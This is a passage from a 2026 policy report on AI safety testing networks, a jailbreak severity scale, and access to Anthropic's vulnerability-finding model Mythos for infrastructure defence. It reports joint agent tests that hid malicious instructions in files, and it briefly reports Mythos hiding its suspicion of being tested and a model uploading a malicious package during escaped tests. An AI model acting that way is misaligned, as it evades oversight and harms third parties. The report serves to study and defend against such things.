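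In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance, on how to choose tests, keep records and make results comparable. The members do not appear to have agreed on mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's test results. They are still discussing how much evaluators should publish. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except about details that would help attackers, such as working jailbreaks.

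### The latest joint test

The network's members have tested models together three times. According to Korea AISI, the first two exercises tested Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2 and Mistral Large, so the network has tested at least one European model. The third exercise took place in 2025, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later one in a November 2026 review of the published record.

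*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes that third exercise, which tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its testers gave 156 tasks in each of nine languages (English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu) to two unnamed models, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one. Some tasks openly requested help with a crime. Others hid a malicious instruction in a file the agent had to read, or made it easy to leak a password by accident.

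The closed model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and the open-weight model passed 23 per cent. These figures understate how safe the models were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete one. The closed model's score ranged from about 33 to 57 per cent depending on the language. With 156 tasks, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about eight points, so chance could explain many of the differences between languages.

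The testers found the clearest disagreements between human graders and two language models that graded the same work. One model's grades differed from the humans' on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The automated graders were usually too lenient, and in one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the humans.

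Human graders also disagreed with each other. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Some graders gave unclear cases a pass or a fail, while others were more likely to mark them as impossible to assess.

These disagreements are a reason for caution about the network's new guidance on automated tests. A language model often scores such tests, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. An Indian utility could not safely rely on those scores for a Hindi-language assistant unless Hindi speakers had checked a good sample of them.

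Canada's testers, who handled Farsi, showed that a fluent reader can help explain a test result. When the user's request was innocent, both models did better in Farsi than in English, even if an attacker had hidden instructions in the material. The testers concluded that the models were less able to follow the attacker's instructions and use their tools in Farsi, rather than more cautious. They expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

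Britain led the part on hacking. Testers from the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on 119 exercises, usually with ten attempts at each. They then varied the set-up. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered the success rate of one model but not the other. The affected model is Model E in the results section but Model F in the summary of findings. South Korea's testers, working on the fraud and leakage tasks, found that temperature made no significant difference to the closed model's safety, which is compatible with the hacking result because the models and tasks were different.

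Some failures were the testers' fault. In one exercise, they told the agent to read encrypt.txt, but the file was named encrypt.py, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. On one of the two sets of exercises, a keyword search found signs of trouble with the test computers in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. A country that used such scores without reading the records of the attempts might underestimate a model's ability to hack.

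Adan and colleagues examined how countries divided the work of testing. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the scoring tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and graded the Kiswahili answers, but there is no record of it running a model. Canada's role was similar, so national wealth does not fully explain the division of labour. India's institute had no representative, although two of the nine languages were Indian. A country can learn a good deal about testing from a role like Kenya's or Canada's and still be unable to repeat the test on the model its own grid uses.

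### What separate testing costs

If ten countries each want to approve the same six models and none accepts another's results, they need 60 test campaigns, compared with six under mutual recognition. If developers release a new version of each model every three months, the yearly totals are 240 and 24. Mutual recognition also requires countries to check each other's laboratories. But even if each of the ten laboratories needed a yearly review that cost as much as a campaign, the total yearly cost would equal that of 34 campaigns.

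Separate testing also gives each country weaker evidence. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for demand forecasts, a country that runs 3,000 independent trials without a failure can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If ten such countries pool their 30,000 trials, they can be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

California's outage-review agents handle about 500 requests a night. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, they would make one mistake every two nights on average, and at 1 in 10,000, one every 20 nights.

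Countries cannot get both the full saving and the full gain in confidence from recognizing each other's test results. If they use recognition to cut 60 campaigns to six, each model is still tested in only 3,000 trials.

| Arrangement for ten countries | Campaigns | Trials behind each approval | Upper bound if nothing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six shared models, each country tests alone | 60 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
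| Six shared models, one campaign each, all accept it | 6 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Six shared models, two campaigns each, all accept them | 12 | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Six shared models, ten campaigns each, results pooled | 60 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ten national models, each used only at home | 10 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The pooled bound of 1 in 10,000 holds only if every country tests the same version of a model, with the same settings and filters, on similar tasks. If only 3,000 of the 30,000 trials are in Telugu, the bound for Telugu is still 1 in 1,000. The trials must also differ from one another, since ten countries that ask a model the same 3,000 questions learn little more than one country would. If an automated grader missed three in ten failures, the pooled bound would weaken to 1 in 7,000.

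The comparison also assumes that countries testing alone keep their results to themselves. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1 in 5,000. Each country's 3,000 trials would have a 45 per cent chance of revealing a failure, so on average four or five of the ten countries would see one and the rest would not. If the countries published their results, they would all know of the problem, even without a formal agreement. The loss therefore comes mostly from secrecy, and a country can avoid much of it while keeping its own laboratory.

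Large pooled tests are worth the effort only for systems that seldom fail. The agents in the joint exercise failed more than half their tasks, and a few hundred trials were enough to show that.

The last row of the table, where each of the ten countries insists on a model built at home, matters most for sovereignty requirements. The countries need only ten campaigns, but because no two use the same model, none can add another's trials to its own. Foreign testers also have little reason to retest a model their own operators will never use. Rules about where a model runs or who operates it do not have this effect, because all ten countries can still use the same weights. Countries with national models could still share test questions and software. Several national institutes already use Inspect, the UK institute's free testing tool, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

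### Lessons from telecom equipment

Makers of telecom equipment have faced this duplication for years. India requires them to have their products tested by approved Indian laboratories, and Huawei ran a centre in Britain, under government oversight, to inspect its products. A company that sells the same router in both countries may have to put it through much the same testing twice.

The mobile industry's answer is the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme, run by the trade body GSMA. Auditors examine how a manufacturer develops its products, and accredited laboratories test the products against shared specifications. Governments can choose whether to use the results.

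For information technology more broadly, governments that have joined the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept each other's security certificates. Since 2014, they have generally done so only for fairly basic scrutiny or for tests based on jointly written requirements. They may also refuse a certificate when the product would protect classified information. India belongs to the arrangement but still runs its own telecom tests. Countries that trust each other's laboratories for office equipment tend to make exceptions for their most sensitive systems, and they would probably do the same for AI in defence.

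Recognition also requires someone to evaluate the testing bodies themselves. The Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC), a group of bodies that accredit laboratories and certifiers, has its members evaluate one another before they accept each other's work. APAC (2026) sets out how it selects, trains and monitors the evaluators. AI testing institutes have no comparable system. The nearest step so far is an October agreement between Britain and Canada, described in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The two countries agreed to work on compatible standards that would "enable recognition" of good security practices and to explore coordinated evaluations, but neither committed to accept the other's test results.

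A certificate is also easier to use for a router than for a rented model. It covers a particular version of the product. The owner of a router can check which version is installed, but an operator with only remote access to a model has to trust the provider to say which version is running.

### Why countries still want their own testers

Repeating a test can be useful because two teams that reach similar answers independently are more convincing than one. For example, the AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI separately put the gap at six to seven months for a newer Chinese model. If every country relied on a single round of testing, any mistakes in it would also spread to all of them.

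Countries can guard against a missed flaw without running ten campaigns per model. If one campaign has a one in five chance of missing a serious flaw, two independent campaigns would both miss it one time in 25. Testing six models twice each takes 12 campaigns, a fifth of the 60 that fully separate testing requires. The second campaign helps less if both teams use the same questions and tools, because they are then likely to miss the same flaws.

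Local testers also know things that foreign ones do not. A laboratory in London is unlikely to have recordings of alarms from Indian substations, and Power Grid would have good reason not to send them, since they could reveal where its network is weak. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect some critical infrastructure to need "sovereign assurance", meaning evaluation by domestic firms that meet a high standard. Their case is partly economic, since they also hope this will help a British testing industry grow.

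Governments also have political reasons to do their own testing. NIST (2026) wrote in February that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for sound measurement. That is normal for a government agency, but it gives India or France a reason not to rely on CAISI alone to compare an American model with a rival.

The Brussels think tank CEPS is more concerned about dependence on developers. Its *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) argues that the AI Office should be able to evaluate AI models' hacking abilities itself instead of taking developers' word for them. It notes that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos.

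The European Commission plans to meet part of this demand. In July it announced a call to set up an EU evaluation capacity that would cover cybersecurity and support the AI Office. The capacity is due to start work in 2027. ENISA and the Commission's research centre will build a secure platform for testing AI in simulated environments, to help operators in sectors such as energy and transport use AI safely. A power company might learn more from this platform than from a general evaluation if the simulations resemble its equipment.

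The AI Office has thus had its enforcement powers for some months, but the new capacity does not exist yet. The office has some testing experience, since it ran some of the hacking tests in the 2025 exercise, but for now it may have to rely on developers' own reports more than CEPS would like.

A national laboratory also needs access to the models it tests. It can download open-weight models without permission, as CAISI and Japan's institute did with Chinese models, and a government can pass a law requiring domestic developers to cooperate. But Britain's experience in September shows that even a well-funded institute can lose access to closed foreign models at another government's request. The EU's legal powers put it in a better position, but mainly for models that developers want to sell in Europe.

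### A common scale for jailbreaks

Testers in different countries can use each other's findings only if they agree on what those findings mean. The June dispute over Fable 5 showed how far they are from such agreement. The US government and Anthropic disagreed completely about how serious the same jailbreak was, and there was no standard either could appeal to.

Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. In an early version, Anthropic proposes five grades for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities, from CJS-0, which is merely informative, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each grade is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors would score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the results:

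- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

If attackers gain nothing new, the grade is CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise, the total score sets the minimum grade. Assessors may raise the grade, for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they may not lower it.

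A jailbreak's grade depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

Anthropic said that much weaker models could do everything the June jailbreak got Fable 5 to do, so the jailbreak would presumably have been rated CJS-0. David Sacks, who spoke of a cyber weapon, would have rated it much higher. The scale would have narrowed the argument to what attackers could already do with other models, though it would not have settled who was right. An outside laboratory can test those other models in a few days, and one in Britain or Japan would have had less at stake than either side.

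The draft comes from companies whose products it would grade, and it gives them an interest in showing that rival models are just as dangerous. Governments would need their own testers to check such comparisons before relying on a grade.

The scale also measures only how useful a jailbreak is to hackers. Someone might find a jailbreak that makes one utility's assistant recommend switching actions that overload a line. It would score low on the number of attacks it works for, and the scale has no separate score for physical damage. The utility would have to judge the danger on its own, mainly from how much the assistant can do before a dispatcher steps in.

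## Access to restricted models and the safety work around them

Developers restrict a few of their strongest models to approved organisations, for agreed purposes and under agreed conditions. Policymakers call this structured access. It matters to infrastructure operators because one restricted model, Anthropic's Mythos, is unusually good at finding flaws in the kind of software they run. India and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited months for access to Mythos.

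### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic announced the first version, Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. It let selected organisations use the model to check their own code through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. According to ThePrint's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026), Anthropic named 12 launch partners, including Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, admitted more than 40 other organisations, and set aside $100 million in credits for their use. Unauthorised users gained access through an outside vendor on the first day. Anthropic found no evidence that this affected its own systems, beyond the vendor's.

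In the best-known result, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, according to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Pradhan reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 in a similar exercise, and that people had to steer it, while Mythos Preview needed only its first instruction. The ratio of about 12 to 1 does not come from a controlled comparison, because Opus 4.6 searched a different version of Firefox and the two searches may have had very different budgets.

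By late May, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. In wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. The library's developers have since fixed the flaw, and a utility whose equipment contains wolfSSL benefits if it installs the update, even if it doesn't use Mythos.

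### How much was new

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Anthropic had announced the two skills together. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

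The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In May, 21 large software organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but they were probably also spending much more on the search. Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was a better test because other AI scanners had already examined its code. Mythos Preview reported five problems in it, but only one was a real security flaw, and it was minor.

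Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, goes further than Epoch AI. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, however, the British government's testers at AISI call Mythos a step up over earlier models, especially on attacks with many steps. It was the first model to complete the 32-step simulated network attack that Kimi K3 later finished once in ten attempts. AISI's result doesn't refute Schneier, because a model can excel at such attacks by exploiting flaws well, even if it is no better at finding them.

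Mythos Preview may still save defenders a lot of work. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the most serious findings from the open-source scan and judged 91 per cent of them real. If a utility's engineers could check 20 reported flaws a week, they would confirm 18 if nine in ten reports were real, but only 10 if half were. A model with fewer false alarms can therefore be much more useful even if it finds nothing that others miss.

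Fixing the flaws has been slow. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the company's public ledger again in September. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings by then, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 92 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51 per cent. The ledger seems to leave out repairs that partners made to their own products, such as Mozilla's 271, so it understates the programme's benefit. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

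### India's seven-month wait

The first partners included no Indian bank, government agency or technology company. Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns* reports that the government asked bodies including CERT-In, its computer emergency agency, to move quickly to protect power grids, telecom networks and banks. On 26 April CERT-In told organisations to install critical patches within 24 hours of release, which few Indian utilities could do.

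Indian officials also asked for Mythos. ThePrint's *Mythos risk prompts India to test for financial software flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic told them the US government would decide who got it and when. India wanted to run the model in a secure facility, preferably in India, and had already chosen a site. Meanwhile, CERT-In tested the Aadhaar national identity system, and Infosys and TCS tested their own software. The two companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to repair flaws.

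On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including operators of power, water and communications networks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not list them. Four days later, Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said fewer than ten Indian organisations, public and private, had received Mythos Preview.

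The US order followed on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) names only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and says that access to other models would continue. Based on that statement, the Indian organisations should have kept access to Mythos Preview. The Wire's *Days After Reports of 'Allowing' India, US Govt Asks Anthropic to Suspend* noted the awkward timing but did not report that any of them had lost access.

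Access to Mythos Preview did change for some organisations. Cisco and Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, told Bloomberg that they still had it, while ENISA learned that its invitation to Glasswing no longer held. Outlook Business reported that it was unclear how Anthropic decided each member's case. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, argues that the export rule explains who kept the model. Both firms that confirmed access are American, so if the rule is the explanation, the Indian members may have lost theirs.

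Later statements from Delhi add to the confusion. On 3 July S. Krishnan of the IT ministry said India was still talking to American officials about joining Glasswing, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reports that ten days later he said the talks were continuing and called US export controls a hurdle. The organisations in the June report may have lost access, though nobody has publicly confirmed this. They may instead not yet have passed Anthropic's security checks, or the report may have been wrong.

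CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos by 3 November, 210 days after Anthropic's announcement. Ministry sources said the agency would send material to the model slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. CERT-In is using limited data in an isolated environment.

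### ENISA and two American companies

ENISA's wait was about two months shorter. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for the agency to get Mythos, and Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Over the last weekend of May, Anthropic told the European Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The June order disrupted that plan. The two sides also spent months negotiating what the access would include.

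By September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 for defensive purposes only. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute did not receive it either, at a time when the White House had asked that American agencies test new models first. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said whether the same request kept version 5.1 from ENISA.

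OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic. In May, while Anthropic was still under pressure, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led OpenAI's talks, offered the Commission a model that could find software flaws. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Osborne also said OpenAI had begun contacting member states and wanted to help defend their utilities. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of OpenAI releasing it on 3 September.

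The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, which had never put Mythos on general release. OpenAI also stood to gain by helping where its rival had not. Still, OpenAI's offer gave the EU an alternative during its talks with Anthropic. A second American supplier protects the EU if one company is cautious or slow, but much less against the US government, which could give both companies the same order.

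### Who kept them out

| Obstacle in 2026 | Who created it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of first partners, April | Anthropic | Left out every Indian organisation |
| Objection to adding partners, late April | White House | Held up the programme's growth |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US Commerce Department | Upset ENISA's planned access |
| Limits on Mythos 5 after the order ended, July | US government | Only approved American organisations could use it |
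| Mythos 5.1 held back, September | Anthropic, at the White House's request in Britain's case | Left Britain and ENISA with older versions |

The White House's reported reason in April was practical. Pradhan notes that it may have feared that the government would not have enough computing power for its own use of Claude if more organisations joined.

None of these obstacles came from a sovereignty requirement in India or the EU. India's wish for a facility on its own soil and ENISA's negotiations over scope may have lengthened the talks, but no source gives either as the reason for the exclusion. India could not have obtained Mythos in April by relaxing its own rules.

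India had no model comparable to Mythos, and a rule requiring Indian models would not have produced one by November. Supporters of domestic AI can still reasonably say that the wait proves their point, since a country with its own comparable model would not have had to ask for access. Kazim Rizvi, who founded the Indian think tank The Dialogue, called the exclusion "a security and sovereignty concern" and recommended asking Washington and Anthropic for access.

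### What a ban would block

A ban on foreign frontier models would create an obstacle on India's side. Less than a week after the news about CERT-In, an official suggested that the government could ask its critical departments to avoid such models completely. A broadly worded request could stop CERT-In from using the model it had spent seven months trying to get. Power Grid might have to refuse a place in Glasswing even if Anthropic offered one.

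The usual reasons for a ban are weaker for this kind of work. A model that scans software can examine a copy without connecting to the live network, so if the US government withdraws access, the scans stop without interrupting the power supply. A backdoor in the model would also have less opportunity to cause damage, provided engineers review its suggested repairs before installing them.

An exception could therefore allow foreign models to test copies of critical software while barring them from running the network. It would have to require the tests to run in isolation. In September, according to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of Python software. CERT-In's isolated environment is a sensible precaution against such accidents.

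The EU's proposed cloud rules could cause a milder form of the same problem. Remote use of Mythos would probably count as a cloud service, so an authority at assurance level 3 might be unable to buy it from an American provider. The authority could try to use the exception for cases where no recognised service can do the job, but it would have to argue that none could before the scan began.

A ban would do the most damage to software that only Indians use. Cisco can scan its own routers with Mythos, and its Indian customers receive the patches. Nobody abroad is likely to scan the software around Aadhaar or a program that Power Grid wrote for itself. Indian banks also add layers of specialised software to their core systems, according to Pradhan, and a foreign vendor's scan won't find a flaw in one of those layers. A country therefore has a greater need for its own access to good scanning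 tools if it writes more of its critical software itself.

### Scanning the payment system

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) is one example of how data localisation complicates such a scan. It runs the Unified Payments Interface, which handles more than 18 billion transactions a month, and sought early access to Mythos. Pradhan points out that auditing its systems with an entirely foreign-based AI would fit poorly with India's push to keep sensitive data in the country.

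Much depends on what data the model needs. It can look for flaws in source code without customers' payment records, so NPCI could remove passwords and keys from a copy of the code and send that abroad. A fuller test, in which the model tries to break into a running system, could use invented accounts. But some faults appear only under real traffic or in real logs, and localisation is meant to protect that traffic and those logs.

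Even code without customer data is sensitive. The provider's servers would hold the code and a list of its weaknesses, possibly weeks before NPCI could fix them. Anyone who stole that list, or a government that obtained it by court order, would know where to attack the system. This risk is a better argument for testing inside India than the privacy of individual payments.

A local facility would solve part of the problem by allowing NPCI's code to stay in India, but Anthropic or the US government could still cut off the service. Anthropic already serves models to Indian customers from Amazon data centres in the country, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, although the article does not say that Mythos is among them.

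### Whether weaker models are enough

India may not need Mythos for most of this work. Anthropic says that public models can already find large numbers of flaws. Customers of its Claude Security tool used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament in May that companies were fixing their software with models less sophisticated than Mythos.

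The experiments by Vidoc and AISLE, which got similar findings from cheaper models, support the same conclusion. Epoch AI adds that AISLE reported even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because recognising a flaw someone else has found may be much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. Pradhan also mentions Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company whose AI agent reportedly found about 1,000 flaws at a pace comparable to Mythos's.

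Indian officials gave a figure of 60 to 70 per cent, but reports differ on what it measures. Prokerala reports that existing models can carry out that share of the testing, while IANS reports that the substitute models have that share of Mythos's capabilities. If Prokerala is right, CERT-In could complete most of its list without Mythos. Like the claim that Indian models reach 80 per cent of the frontier, the IANS figure gives little indication of whether a model can do a particular job. Neither report names the substitutes, and the models known to have done such work in India are foreign, so a strict ban on foreign models could remove them too.

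A cheaper model is weakest at writing exploits, where Mythos Preview was clearly ahead. Defenders need this skill because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows which repairs are urgent. Epoch AI reports that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both noted that Mythos Preview could chain several minor flaws into a serious attack. A team without that help might leave those flaws for later.

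Mythos Preview's advantage was also temporary. If it was seven months ahead of the trend in April, ordinary progress would have reached the same level by about November, when CERT-In got access. Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within six to 12 months of June. Open-weight models trail by six or seven months on hacking skills, so a downloadable model about as good as Mythos Preview may appear around the end of 2026, if it has not already. Both operators and attackers could then use one without anyone's permission. Early access is most useful before that happens, and the Indian government was negotiating for nearly all of that time.

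### Warnings, safeguards and methods

Besides access to the model, Glasswing's members get early information about security flaws. The software industry usually publishes details of a flaw 90 days after someone finds it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. A member that finds a flaw in its own code can start fixing it that day, without waiting for publication. Members also exchange information about what the model is finding, which gives them an early idea of what attackers with similar tools might try.

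Some of their methods are available to others. Anthropic offers approved security teams the instructions that members wrote for the model, a tool that maps likely targets in a program, and software that divides a large scan among several agents and sorts the results. Cisco published a specification for building an evaluation system like its own. An Indian team could use that specification with an open-weight model but would have to adapt anything designed around Claude.

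Safeguards can also hinder defenders, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from a utility or an attacker. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved professionals work without some of the filters. Ghosh (2026) reports in *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models To More Cybersecurity Teams* that in October the company combined the program with Glasswing and opened its strongest models to more security teams. An operator subject to a ban could not apply.

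Governments with early access can examine a model's safeguards themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, American officials and private companies helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Testers may also notice unsettling behaviour. Pradhan cites reports that Mythos showed signs of suspecting it was being tested in about 29 per cent of the records examined, often without saying so. A country that reads only the developer's summary has to trust the developer to report such behaviour accurately.

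### The EU's blueprint

In July the European Commission announced that it would work with ENISA on a European blueprint for structured access to AI models with advanced cybersecurity skills. This guidance is meant to help public bodies and companies gain access under clear conditions. Techzine reported in September that work on the blueprint was under way and that the EU's secure testing platform was due by the end of 2026.

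The blueprint could not require Anthropic to give a European grid company access to Mythos, nor could it override an American export order. The AI Act gives the Commission power to examine a model such as Mythos for dangers, but a utility that wanted to search its own code with Mythos would still need an agreement with Anthropic.

Guidance could nonetheless prevent some of the trouble that ENISA had. It could set out in advance which organisations qualify and what security they need, so that they don't each spend months negotiating. It could also recommend terms covering newer versions, who may see the flaws a scan reveals, and how much notice a user gets before access ends. Companies would be more likely to accept such terms if many European buyers asked for the same ones.

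The Commission advises organisations to start now, using the AI tools already available, including open-source models, to find and fix flaws. A grid company could do this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, where no outsider would see the code. If it later gained access to Mythos, it could scan the same software again and learn how much the first scan had missed.

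## Rules that combine national control with shared testing

A ban on foreign models would prevent operators from using the models that outside laboratories have tested most. Some European telecom, energy and defence organisations are keeping foreign technology but changing who runs it.

### A foreign supplier and a domestic operator

EDF keeps nearly 80 per cent of its data in its own private cloud. In November 2025 it chose two French "trusted clouds", S3NS and Bleu, to complement that cloud (EDF, 2025). Both run American software. S3NS uses Google's, and Bleu, which Capgemini set up with the telecom company Orange, uses Microsoft's.

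The French defence company Thales controls S3NS, and only S3NS employees operate its cloud, PREMI3NS, according to Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering*. Google still writes the updates. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* explains that S3NS diverts each update to a quarantine environment that holds no customer data. Automated tools take the new program apart and compare its behaviour with the previous version's, and S3NS then decides whether to install it. About five million components change each year, or nearly 14,000 a day, and S3NS has only about 200 people, so software must do most of the checking. S3NS can also read Google's source code. SecNumCloud, the French state's security qualification for clouds, requires S3NS to undergo an audit every year.

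Like other code audits, these checks would not reveal a backdoor in a model's weights, but a quarantine environment would be a good place to test a new version of a model. The host could run the old and new versions on a grid operator's recorded alarms and hold back the new one if it made more mistakes. Test results from foreign laboratories would still apply if the host used the same version and filters as the laboratories did.

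The drawback is that some AI services arrive later. S3NS rents out Nvidia chips, according to Futurum Group's *S3NS & Sovereignty*, so a customer could run an open-weight model on them. But Thales describes managed AI services, in which the host would also supply the model, as a later addition.

SAP (2025) announced that OpenAI for Germany, a project to offer the US company's models to the German public sector, would start in 2026. It would run on Microsoft's technology at Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary according to Verdict. To keep the models running if Germany's relations with Washington broke down, Delos would need a copy of the weights and the ability to operate them without OpenAI's help. A buyer should settle both points in the contract.

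### What an air-gapped contract allows

Defence organisations go further and disconnect the cloud from its supplier. NATO has bought an air-gapped Google cloud for its analysis and training centre, according to Google Cloud (2025). Techzine's *Google to provide air-gapped Distributed Cloud to German Bundeswehr* reports that the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, are to have two such clouds in their own data centres by the end of 2027. BWI, the Bundeswehr's IT company, says it will check updates before installing them.

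Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* requires a customer that operates the cloud itself to install each new release within 30 days of notice. Under these standard terms, BWI would have 30 days to check a release and no right to refuse an update that made a system worse, though defence buyers may have negotiated better terms.

The terms are stricter for Google's own generative models. In April 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced that Google would bring its Gemini models to customers' own data centres. Under the standard terms, however, Google offers the generative models on its agent platform only with a cloud that it operates. Customers can send questions to these models but may not download any part of them. A ministry that insists on operating the cloud itself therefore cannot use them, although it can still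 install an open-weight model.

If Washington ordered Google to withdraw, Google could not switch off an isolated site remotely, because it would have no connection to the site. A ministry that ran its own site could physically carry on, but the standard terms require it to delete the software when the contract ends. A ministry that relied on Google's staff would also have to replace them. Microsoft offers a similar service that runs large models on a customer's disconnected hardware. Phillips (2026) says in *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models* that Microsoft supports the updates, so those could also stop in a dispute.

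One of Google's conditions also hinders shared testing, because a customer may publish benchmark results only if it includes everything needed to repeat the test and lets Google test the customer's own public products. An army that used radar recordings in a test could hardly publish them, so it could not publish the scores either. A government that wanted to pool results with its allies could require every such contract to include the right to share them with approved testing bodies.

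### Open weights on a telecom company's machines

Orange has an arrangement with fewer conditions. In August 2025 it began deploying two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on its own infrastructure. It plans to adapt them into smaller models for particular tasks, such as diagnosing complex network faults, without sending sensitive network data outside its data centres (Orange, 2025).

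Orange holds its own copies of OpenAI's open weights, decides when to install a new version, and can itself stop the service. If relations between France and the United States broke down, those copies would keep working, though OpenAI might not offer a successor. Orange could then switch to another developer's open weights, but it would have to redo its adaptations on the new model.

Adapting a model also makes outside test results less useful. According to Red Hat, AT&T trained a telecom model, OTel 2.0, by updating every parameter of an existing base model. A laboratory's findings about the base model may not hold for the adapted one. AT&T would have to repeat the safety tests after each round of training, so shared test questions and software would help it more than another country's certificate.

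No power company appears to have announced a comparable deployment for live operations, but the French state runs a similar service, Albert, for its ministries. Albert offers many language models for more than a hundred uses, on government or SecNumCloud infrastructure, according to the Assemblée nationale's inquiry report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026).

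The inquiry also found that approved tools do not stop staff from using others. In a government survey of 1,867 public employees, 85 per cent said they used the tools their employer provided, but 55 per cent admitted also using chatbots informally. The inquiry expects this to continue as long as staff think the free American tools are better. A dispatcher who pastes an alarm log into a public chatbot defeats the purpose of a sovereignty requirement, so an operator that wants control over its data also needs a model its staff are happy to use.

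### A foreign model with a domestic fallback

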